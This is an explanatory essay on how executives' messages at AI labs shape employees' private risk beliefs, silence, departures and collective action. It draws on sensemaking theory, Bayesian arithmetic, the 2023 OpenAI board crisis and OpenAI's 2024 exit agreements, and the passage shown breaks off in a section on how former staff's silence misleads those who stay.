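# How leadership communication shapes employee risk beliefs inside AI labs

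## How leaders' messages can change what staff believe, say or do

Leadership communication inside an AI lab consists of the memos, chat messages and meetings through which executives tell staff what is happening and why. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, all employ people who study how AI systems could do harm. These employees often encounter problems before regulators or journalists do, but they also hear about them from their managers. When a company faces controversy over something like a firing or a military contract, its leaders give their account of events to staff first.

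Outsiders cannot easily tell how leaders' messages affect staff. The messages may change employees' risk beliefs, meaning how likely and how bad each person privately thinks harm from AI is. Or they may change only what employees say, or who stays at the lab.

The difference matters because many people count on employees to detect a dangerous decision by a company and stop it or change it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry,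 reports that in other industries whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light, and internal audits 16.5%. Fraud is easier to expose, though, because it is illegal and leaves traces in the books, whereas a hazard in an AI system may break no law and may come down to a judgement about how the system will behave next year. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, also relies on staff. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it leaves the disclosure of catastrophic risks to a loosely defined subset of employees rather than requiring it of the companies.

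Better protection might get staff to voice a well-founded worry if leaders have only made them keep quiet about it. But if leaders can talk staff out of the worry itself, the people best placed to notice the danger stop looking for it, and hotlines and legal protections won't revive the worry.

Anthropic's staff hear often from their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February 2026 that he spends between a third and 40% of his time on company culture. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* that Amodei holds a meeting of the whole staff every two weeks. He brings a document of three or four pages and talks for an hour about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. These talks add up to about 26 hours a year, and a large fraction of the company's 2,500 employees attend. Between meetings, he answers questions and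 posts his thoughts on Slack, the office chat system.

### Sensemaking and sensegiving

Organisation researchers use the term "sensemaking" for the process by which people settle on an account of a confusing event so that they can act. An engineer does this when they learn that the head of a safety team has left overnight, decide from the timing and a few chat messages that the cause was a quarrel over pay, and go back to work.

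The organisational psychologist Karl Weick popularised the term "sensemaking". It literally means "the making of sense", he wrote in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), in a passage reprinted in Long's *Social Psychology of Risk Weick Collection*. The book gives the process seven properties, several of which bear directly on an AI lab. People make sense of events with others, in hindsight, from a few cues, and in a way that protects their idea of who they are. The last property is that plausibility drives the process more than accuracy does. Weick remarked, in a line quoted in *Plausibility over Accuracy* (2013), that executives seldom produce accuracy anyway, and he did not think this a big problem for his theory. He borrowed from another psychologist, Fiske, the prediction that people will believe what accounts for their experience and is also "attractive, emotionally appealing, and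 goal relevant". For someone who joined a lab to make AI safe and owns shares in it, some accounts of a scandal serve their goals much better than others.

*Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) argued that people act before they understand. They do or say something, then look back and infer from it what they must think. Weick put this as "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" People usually drop such inferences easily. They hold on to them when the act was public, voluntary and impossible to take back, because they then need a good reason for having done it. That reason becomes an assumption, which is among the last things anyone examines when something goes wrong.

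Weick's main case was the Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate gas killed thousands of people in December 1984. A September 1982 report had listed safety violations at the plant, and managers announced that they had corrected them all. In Weick's reading, people at the plant then took safety for granted while it deteriorated in several places at once. Managers eventually disconnected the refrigeration that kept the gas cool, which they regarded as a fairly safe way to save electricity and recover coolant for use elsewhere. Uncontrolled heating in one tank later burst the safety valves. Management had also kept the production of the gas secret, partly to prevent "unnecessary" alarm, and Weick thought this secrecy was one of the last contributors to the crisis that workers considered.

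A leader's statement can therefore shape beliefs about danger with little persuasion. The managers who said that all was well had committed themselves to that claim, and later decisions were based on it. Weick's evidence is thin for so strong a claim. He reinterpreted other people's accounts of the disaster, mainly a book and newspaper reports, and nobody had asked the workers before and after the 1982 announcement how dangerous they thought the plant was. Bhopal shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates or how strong it is.

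Sensegiving is an attempt, usually by a leader, to get others to adopt a particular account of events. A chief executive who tells an all-hands meeting that the safety lead left "for personal reasons, on good terms" is sensegiving, whether or not the statement is true. The term comes from *Sensemaking and sensegiving in strategic change initiation* (Gioia and Chittipeddi, 1991), an ethnography of a large public university during the first year of a strategic change. The paper divides that year into four phases. In envisioning, the leader works out a picture of where the organisation stands, and in signaling, the leader presents that picture to others. The picture changes in re-visioning, and a revised version goes out in energizing. These last two phases can repeat. The process thus alternates between taking in information and giving it out, so the leader does more than broadcast. However,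 the study covered only one university, and the dispute there was about strategy. Whether a university should change course depends partly on what its people want, so a leader can make an answer true by getting everyone to support it, whereas getting everyone to agree that an AI system is safe does not make it safe.

### Four ways in which visible opinion can shift

Suppose a lab's leaders address a controversy, and staff sound calmer by the end of the month. This could have happened in four ways, which can all operate at once.

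Updating is a change in private belief in response to a message or evidence. For example, an employee who thought a system was probably dangerous might hear an explanation and come to think it probably is not.

Selection changes a group's average view through who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Some of this happened at Bhopal, where a former project engineer recalled that many skilled people became depressed and left when the plant seemed to have no future. Selection also happens during hiring. All candidates at Anthropic go through a culture interview, and according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled having to say how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous workplace forum that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy, and that the interviewer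 did not seem to like it. If the question works as intended, the company hires people who take the danger seriously before any leader has spoken to them. It may also select for people who know what to say, and some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

Silence means withholding a concern one still holds, out of fear or because speaking seems useless. The signatures on the *Right to Warn* letter are a small example of the fear. All four of the then-current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, and the only current employee of any lab who gave a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Leaders can produce silence without asking for it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection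 Right on Its First Try* says that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to everyone still inside. Speaking can also seem useless. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports a survey of frontier lab employees by AIWI, in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more pessimistic than their colleagues, but the unanimity is still striking.

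Communication can also help staff coordinate by showing them what their colleagues think, so that they act together even if their beliefs about AI don't change. For example, 30 worried employees might each be willing to sign a protest letter if at least 20 others will, but nobody signs because each thinks only four or five colleagues feel the same. If someone then asks a hostile question at an all-hands and half the room applauds, all 30 might sign by evening. Leaders can use the same mechanism. Amodei said he wanted a company in which "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". A meeting is a much better way to create that belief about colleagues than a private email, because everyone present can see who else is listening.

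These four effects become harder to separate over time. If Weick was right that people learn what they think from what they say, an employee who spends a year repeating the company's line to friends and reporters, at first against their own judgement, may come to believe it, so that silence becomes updating. Futility can also change beliefs. Weick cited the political scientist Robert Jervis for the idea that people are readier to perceive a threat when they think they can do something about it. Someone who is sure that no one will act on a warning has less reason to keep looking for things to warn about. Over a few weeks, however, the four effects are distinct enough to count separately, and updating, selection and silence can be described with arithmetic.

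### How much a reassurance is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a benchmark for how far a message ought to move a careful listener. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of danger = old odds of danger × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a message is the chance of hearing it if the system is dangerous, divided by the chance of hearing it if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the message is equally likely either way, so it should not change how dangerous staff believe the system is.

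Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. She knows that her leaders reassure staff 95% of the time when a system is safe and 90% of the time when it is dangerous. When they reassure staff at an all-hands meeting, the likelihood ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95. Her odds fall to about 0.237, which lowers her probability by about one percentage point, to about 19%.

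A warning would change her estimate far more, because warnings are rare and danger makes them twice as likely. These leaders warn 5% of the time when the system is safe and 10% of the time when it is dangerous, so a warning doubles her odds to 0.5 and raises her estimate to 33%.

Before the meeting, she can work out that she has a 94% chance of hearing a reassurance, which would lower her estimate to 19%, and a 6% chance of hearing a warning, which would raise it to 33%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is the 20% she started with. This holds whatever the numbers are. If a listener is sure in advance that the meeting will leave her calmer, either she should be calmer already or she is treating the meeting as stronger evidence than it is.

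Habitual reassurance therefore carries little information for someone who knows the habit, but it can seem very informative to someone who doesn't. Suppose a new colleague starts with the same 20% estimate and hears the same speech, but believes that these leaders are candid and would offer reassurance about a dangerous system only 20% of the time. His likelihood ratio is 20/95, and his estimate drops to 5%. He has reasoned correctly from a wrong premise about the leaders. The table shows both cases, along with that of a leader who routinely warns.

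| What the listener believes about the leaders | Message | Chance of it if safe | Chance of it if dangerous | Estimate moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They nearly always reassure | Reassurance | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| They nearly always reassure | Warning | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| They are candid | Reassurance | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| They are candid | Warning | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| They nearly always warn | Warning | 90% | 95% | 21% |
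| They nearly always warn | Reassurance | 10% | 5% | 11% |

A reputation for candour is valuable to a leader because it makes staff more likely to believe both warnings and reassurances. Amodei told his interviewer that he speaks plainly to get a reputation for "telling the company the truth about what's happening". If he has earned that reputation, his staff are right to change their beliefs substantially in response to what he says. If he has the reputation without the candour, they would need to compare his past reassurances with what happened afterwards to find out. In a company that hires fast, many people have not been there long enough to do that.

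Some leaders in the AI industry do warn of danger routinely. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a document called an S-1, which lists the risks to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's S-1, from October 2026, includes the possibility that its technology poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That would be astonishing from most companies, but Anthropic's leaders have talked this way for years, and lawyers use the risk section of a filing to list everything that could go wrong. A reader who knows both facts should barely change their view of the risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He was comparing it with what he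 expected Anthropic to write, and by that standard a mild warning counts as reassurance.

Leaders don't have to lie for the ratio to come out this way. They may reassure staff about a dangerous system because no one has told them it is dangerous. The calculation also covers only messages that the listener has to take on trust. If the chief executive shows the test results, an engineer who can read them will revise their beliefs based on the results, and the speaker's habits will matter much less, though someone still chose which results to show.

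Real employees may depart from the benchmark in either direction, and studies of other workplaces have measured how much leaders' messages move people. The benchmark still helps interpret the episodes at AI labs. When staff seem to change their views a lot after a routine reassurance, either they trusted the speaker a great deal, the message contained real evidence, or something other than belief updating caused the apparent change.

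### Costly signals

When staff know that leaders often say things without believing them, a leader who wants to be believed has to do something that a leader without the conviction would not do. A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive to make if it were false, so it carries more information than words alone. Suppose that leaders would postpone a lucrative product 30% of the time when a system is dangerous and only 2% of the time when it is safe. A postponement then has a likelihood ratio of 15, which would raise an employee's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to 79%. The ratio depends on the difference between the two rates, so an expense that a leader would bear just as readily in either case gives staff no information about the danger, however large it is.

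In actual cases, it is harder to tell whether a company's choice cost it money. Anthropic refused a deal that would have given the US military unfettered use of its technology, and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, on safety grounds. Both choices look costly, but Axios pointed out that it is unclear whether either reduced revenue on balance, and that Anthropic's Claude app reached the top of the US app store charts after the quarrel with the military. An employee who thinks the publicity made up for the lost contracts should learn less from the refusal than one who thinks it hurt the company, and neither can be certain who is right.

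A company's actions can also undercut what its leaders say. In February 2026, the same month Amodei described his candour with staff, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling more dangerous models. The pledge was not to continue training its AI past a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The company cited competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, and critics saw the change as a move away from its founding identity. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the two developments side by side. Staff who did the same might reasonably have concluded that the competitive position had worsened, that the commitment had been weaker than it looked, or both.

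Even when leaders clearly sacrifice something to back up what they say, they show only that they believe it, and they may still be wrong. If a lab's executives give up a billion dollars over a danger, staff learn that the executives are worried. That worry is good evidence about the danger only to the extent that the executives are good judges of it.

### Departures and silence in numbers

Anyone who looks only at a lab's average risk estimate can mistake worried staff leaving or hiding their views for staff changing their minds. In a hypothetical lab of 100 people, 30 put the risk of serious harm at 30% and the other 70 put it at 5%, so the average is 12.5%. The leaders give a reassuring speech that persuades nobody, and 15 of the worried people leave. The average among the remaining 85 is 9.4%. In an anonymous survey, five of the 15 worried people who stayed do not trust the anonymity and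 answer 5%, which they think is the safe answer. The survey average is 7.9%.

| Stage | Staff | Report 30% | Report 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speech | 100 | 30 | 70 | 12.5% |
| After 15 worried people leave | 85 | 15 | 70 | 9.4% |
| After 5 of the worried hide their view | 85 | 10 | 75 | 7.9% |

Measured concern has fallen by more than a third, although nobody has changed their mind. About two thirds of the fall comes from people leaving and the rest from people staying silent. Someone who saw only the first and last averages, and assumed the same 100 people had answered both times, would conclude that the speech had led the worried group to halve its estimate, from 30% to about 15%. The leaders might draw the same conclusion and sincerely tell staff at the next all-hands that concern inside the company is receding.

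Hiring can change the average estimate even if nobody leaves. If the original 100 stay and the lab recruits another 100 people who put the risk at 5%, the average drops to 8.75%. The average rises if recruitment favours worried people, as Anthropic's interview question may do. At a fast-growing company, averages from consecutive years describe largely different groups of people. To find out whether people have changed their minds, researchers have to ask the same individuals twice, including those who have left, and make it safe for them to answer truthfully.

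### How an AI lab differs from an ordinary firm

Three features of the labs make all four effects stronger than they would be at most companies. Many of the staff joined for a stated mission, so a leader's account of a scandal also bears on whether they were right to join. Anthropic's careers page tells applicants that the mission "is what we're all here for". Many also own shares that may make them rich. In June 2026, Nolan (2026) expected Anthropic's stock market listing to make hundreds of its employees millionaires, at a valuation of a trillion dollars or more. By August the target was two trillion, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Experienced researchers are also scarce, so losing them would hurt the company, which gives leaders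 a strong reason to care what their staff think.

Owning shares gives employees a motive to believe leaders' reassurances about risk, and a reason to keep quiet if they don't. But at Anthropic the shares also carry votes. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its mission. The founders therefore have a practical reason to care what staff believe, in addition to any interest in telling them the truth.

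## OpenAI, November 2023: the staff letter that brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days, nearly everyone at the company had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. During those days, executives wrote to staff, met with them and negotiated in their name, while the directors explained very little.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board answered to a mission rather than to investors and could dismiss the chief executive, so in principle it could stop the company from doing something dangerous. Four directors voted to remove Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work there.

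### Five days

De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) recounted in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* that Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday 17 November and found the board there. The directors announced that he was leaving because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chair, and he soon quit. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

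At an all-hands meeting that followed, Sutskever responded to the suggestion that Altman's removal was a coup, saying he understood the word but disagreed with it. He told staff the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (software that can reason the way people do) benefits all of humanity. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element" to it.

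On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo, which Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed in full. He wrote that the news had surprised the executives too, and that they had talked to the board several times, trying to understand its reasons. But he said "definitively" that the board's decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". He acknowledged that people might feel confused, sad and afraid, promised updates, and told them the leadership was behind them "1000%".

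Altman and Brockman were at Altman's house that morning designing a backup company called Phoenix, according to the notes to Farnam Street's podcast interview *Greg Brockman*. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account was secondhand, so it is better evidence of what the directors believed than of what anyone said on the phone.

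At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained Altman's firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

Talks over the weekend raised hopes that Altman would return, and on Sunday he posted a photograph of himself at the office wearing a visitor's badge. That night the board told staff he was not coming back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the video streaming site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research unit, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, seemed to suggest that their colleagues could join them. Some staff stayed up all night debating what to do, and dozens posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit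 Unless Board Resigns* (2023).

In a letter released on Monday, the signatories told the directors that "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. They said they would do so imminently unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors, and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also signed, shortly after posting that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

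Fox Business's copy of the letter had more than 500 names (*OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). Silicon Republic (2023) counted 599 on the published version and put the total at about 700. The letter had 738 signatures by 5:10 pm Eastern time and 747 by the end of the day, out of 770 employees, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but no one seems to have shown that any were false.

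The directors held out a little longer, while staff received another memo describing "intense discussions" to unify the company. Altman returned as chief executive five days after the firing, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

### Whose account the staff had

Much of what the 747 signatories knew about the dispute had come through the executives. In the letter, they accused the board of "negotiating in bad faith" and described a leadership team that "carefully listened to your concerns" and asked many times for specific facts. Few of the signatories can have witnessed any of this themselves.

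The staff alleged in their letter that the directors had told executives that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever described the exchange in an October 2025 deposition for co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner had replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. The letter left out the executives' warning, so an employee reading it could easily have taken Toner's reply for a plan.

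In one respect, staff did simply adopt the only full account on offer. The board's public explanation was a single sentence, and the signatories complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence". Nadella, an outsider with far more leverage than the staff, testified in 2026 that he also "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

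But the executives could not fully explain the firing either. Lightcap admitted in his memo that they were still trying to understand it. They could describe in detail how the board had behaved since Friday, and the letter is mostly about that. Staff could believe the whole letter and still not know whether Altman had misled the board.

Sutskever had made a detailed case against Altman in a 52-page memo to the three outside directors. The memo began by alleging "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said in an interview that year that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she described a pattern of behaviour with "no single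 cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

Sutskever's deposition partly explains the secrecy. Before the firing, he kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. After the firing, the directors may have withheld the evidence because publishing it would have exposed Murati as its main source while she was running the company. They may also have seen no need to prepare an explanation. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

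Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter, although they knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, since he had written it and she had supplied the material. Their signatures suggest that staff did not sign only because they had heard one side, and that a fuller explanation from the board would not have been enough to stop the letter, though it might well have slowed it. But they are only two people, and both had unusual reasons to sign, since the board had just replaced Murati and much of the company blamed Sutskever for the crisis.

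### Why people signed

Fear that the company would collapse is the motive best supported by first-hand accounts. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had backed Altman's return only because she believed it was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate" and feared the company would otherwise collapse into Microsoft, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Sutskever told the same court that "the company would have been destroyed" if he had not changed sides, and he called the move "a Hail Mary". He did not withdraw what he had written about Altman's honesty.

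Campbell and Sutskever were recalling their motives two and a half years later, in a bitter lawsuit. People may also find it easier to remember a respectable motive, such as saving the company, than a less respectable one. Musk's lawyers had called Campbell as a witness, though she told the court that Musk's AI company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman on 18 May 2026, but the jury was ruling on Musk's claims about the company's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to fire Altman.

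Staff reasonably feared that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and acting on that fear made it more reasonable. On Saturday, executives who wanted him back predicted that the company could not survive without him. By Monday evening, more than 700 people were threatening to leave for jobs waiting at Microsoft, and the prediction was close to a fact. Nadella testified that Microsoft had made contingency plans to hire Altman and other staff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Each signature made collapse more likely if the board held firm, which gave the next person a better reason to sign.

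Employees also had a financial reason to sign. The firing had thrown into doubt a sale of up to $1 billion of their shares at an $86 billion valuation, according to Financial Times reporting that Today in the Markets reposted. Split evenly among 770 people, that would be $1.3 million each, although actual holdings must have varied enormously. An unsigned summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, adds that the investment firm Thrive Capital signalled it would go ahead with a planned investment only if Altman returned. If so, the employees' payout depended on his return. No one has testified to signing for the money, but few people would admit to that. Sutskever said under oath that he was not worried about losing his own shares that weekend, and his lawyer then stopped him from saying what they were worth.

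Loyalty certainly moved some people, but it is less clear whom they were loyal to. The letter refers to "the company we work for and cherish", while the slogan on X was about colleagues. "Everyone at @OpenAI is united", wrote Noam Brown, a research scientist who had signed. Yet De Vynck and colleagues had reported two days earlier that some employees saw Altman's drive to turn OpenAI into a leading business as a betrayal of its mission. Only about 23 people did not sign, so unless all of those critics were among them, some people who thought Altman was betraying the mission signed a demand for his return.

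The best-known person who refused to sign is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should have resigned but objected to details of the letter, particularly that it did not call for an independent new board. The letter did ask for two "lead independent directors", but one of the two people it suggested, Bret Taylor, had close ties to Altman. Aschenbrenner also said that there was pressure to sign. OpenAI fired him in 2024, reportedly for leaking, which he disputes. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that he says the company questioned him about his team's "loyalty". This is the account of one man who left on bad terms, and it doesn't show how many others felt the pressure or gave in to it. But if staff suspected in November that the company would remember who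 had not signed, they had a reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the board.

Signatures on the letter were only a loose guide to employees' opinions. Aschenbrenner wanted the board to go but did not sign, and Sutskever signed even though he had written the case for firing Altman.

### Granovetter's threshold model

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how a crowd can act almost unanimously without agreeing. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted, perhaps out of caution, or because they don't much care about the cause but would hate to be left out.

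Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end with one rioter. A reporter would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a vandal, even though their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51.

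The general rule is short. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is no higher than r, with thresholds now expressed as shares of the crowd. If a share r has joined so far, the share who will have joined at the next step is F(r). Starting from nobody, the process runs until it first reaches a point where

F(r) = r

At that point everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. A tiny change in F can move this point from one end of the scale to the other.

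Petitions work in much the same way, and a threat to resign fits the model especially well. Ten people who threaten to quit may lose their jobs, but 700 are likely to get their way, and those who refuse to join them may see most of their colleagues leave. The table shows one invented set of thresholds that produces the real total.

| Group | People | Names needed before they sign | Total once they have signed |
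|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that the board was wrong about Altman | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Unsure about Altman, afraid of a collapse | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Unwilling to stand apart from colleagues | 397 | 350 | 747 |
| Will not sign | 23 | – | 747 |

Here 97% of the staff sign, although only 13% of them are sure the board was wrong about Altman. If one person in the first group had doubts and didn't sign, the letter would stop at 99 names, and newspapers would report that most of OpenAI's staff had declined to support their former chief executive.

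Several events that weekend would have lowered OpenAI employees' thresholds for signing. Microsoft's promise of jobs made the threat to leave much less risky, so the letter was a weaker costly signal than a threat to quit with no job lined up. The posts on X let employees count likely allies before there was a letter to sign. Once senior people had signed, their subordinates could sign with less fear, and may have become more afraid not to.

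Each signature is also less informative when nearly everyone signs, for the same reason that a reassurance is less informative when it is routine. Suppose that half the staff thought the board was wrong about Altman and that 99% of them signed. For 97% of all staff to have signed, 95% of the other half must have signed too. An outsider who saw a 50% chance that a given employee thought the board was wrong should then raise that estimate to only 51% after seeing the employee's name. A missing name would be much stronger evidence and should lower the estimate to 17%. The real proportions could be quite different, and an outsider can't work them out from the count when almost everyone signs.

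None of this shows that the signatories lacked conviction. The total would have been the same if all 747 had been furious with the board since Friday. The order in which people signed might help distinguish shared conviction from a cascade, since doubters sign late in a cascade, but the press reported only a few totals from a single day. Private interviews that week would have helped more.

### What the letter leaves open about AI risk

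The letter's signatories took a position only on who should run the company, not on how likely or how bad harm from AI might be. They used the word "safety" once, to praise their own work, and "mission" four times without defining it. A researcher who feared a catastrophe and a colleague who thought such fears were silly could therefore both sign without contradicting themselves.

Some people may even have signed because they were worried about AI. Nadella had said that Altman's new unit at Microsoft would be "setting a new pace for innovation", and anyone who thought AI was already moving too fast could have preferred an intact OpenAI, even under a chief executive they distrusted. Campbell's testimony is consistent with this. She backed Altman's return because she thought OpenAI needed him, but she does not seem to have become less worried about AI. She was concerned afterwards that the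 new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and she left the company at the end of 2024.

Weak evidence suggests that safety researchers were slower to sign. An OpenAI paper on using AI to interpret the inner workings of neural networks listed ten authors, and an outside reader checked for their names when the letter had about 700 signatures. One had left the company, and only five of the other nine had signed. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, and some may have been asleep or signed later.

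Lightcap's Saturday memo is the message most likely to have changed employees' beliefs about risk. Sutskever had just defended the firing by appealing to the mission, so an employee might reasonably have wondered whether the board had discovered something dangerous. Lightcap ruled that out. Toner later told the court that ChatGPT's safety had not been the directors' main worry, which largely supports the memo and suggests that employees who became less afraid of a hidden danger that Saturday were probably right to.

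Lightcap's memo went beyond the evidence. McCauley alleged at the trial that Altman had misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI launched that month, needed an internal safety review. Sutskever's memo to the board had covered the same dispute, although he later admitted that he knew of it only second-hand and did not know whether the review had taken place. An employee who trusted the word "definitively" in Lightcap's memo would have had no reason to ask about the review. Lightcap may not have known about the allegation, since he said he was still trying to find out why the board had acted.

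## OpenAI from 2024: exit agreements and resignation letters

An employee who doubts an executive's account of events can ask someone who has left the company. But until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who answered frankly risked losing a large sum of money under their exit agreements, and many staff at the time seem not to have known this. The terms became public in the same week that both heads of the company's long-term safety team resigned.

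### What departing staff had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Piper reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left without signing and expected to lose a huge sum.

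Some departing employees had seven days to sign their exit agreements, and OpenAI pushed back when at least two of them asked for longer, according to Business Insider. OpenAI also had leverage because its shares did not trade publicly, so staff could sell them only in sales that the company organised. When one departing employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI told him that he could be shut out of those sales.

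Leaders responded within a day. A spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Altman apologised on X, in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said the provision should never have been in any document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The wording had been standard since 2019. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

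Piper then published documents that executives had signed. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, which gave the company broad powers to take back vested shares. Brad Lightcap, who had assured staff in November 2023 that Altman's firing had nothing to do with malfeasance, had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Executives often sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman lied. But employees could now check his account against the documents, and the board had given them no such evidence in 2023.

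Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the regular weekly company meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit contract and told current staff about the change. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported one exception, for people whose clause was mutual and so also bound the company. Senior people, who tend to know the most, are probably the most likely to have negotiated such a clause. On share sales, OpenAI said only that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

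### How silence misleads the people who stay

Suppose half of the people who leave a lab leave because they are worried about safety. When leavers are free to talk, 60% of the worried ones criticise the company in public, and nobody else does. If a colleague who is free to talk leaves without criticising the company, an employee should lower her estimate that he was worried from 50% to 29%, because a worried person would probably have said something.

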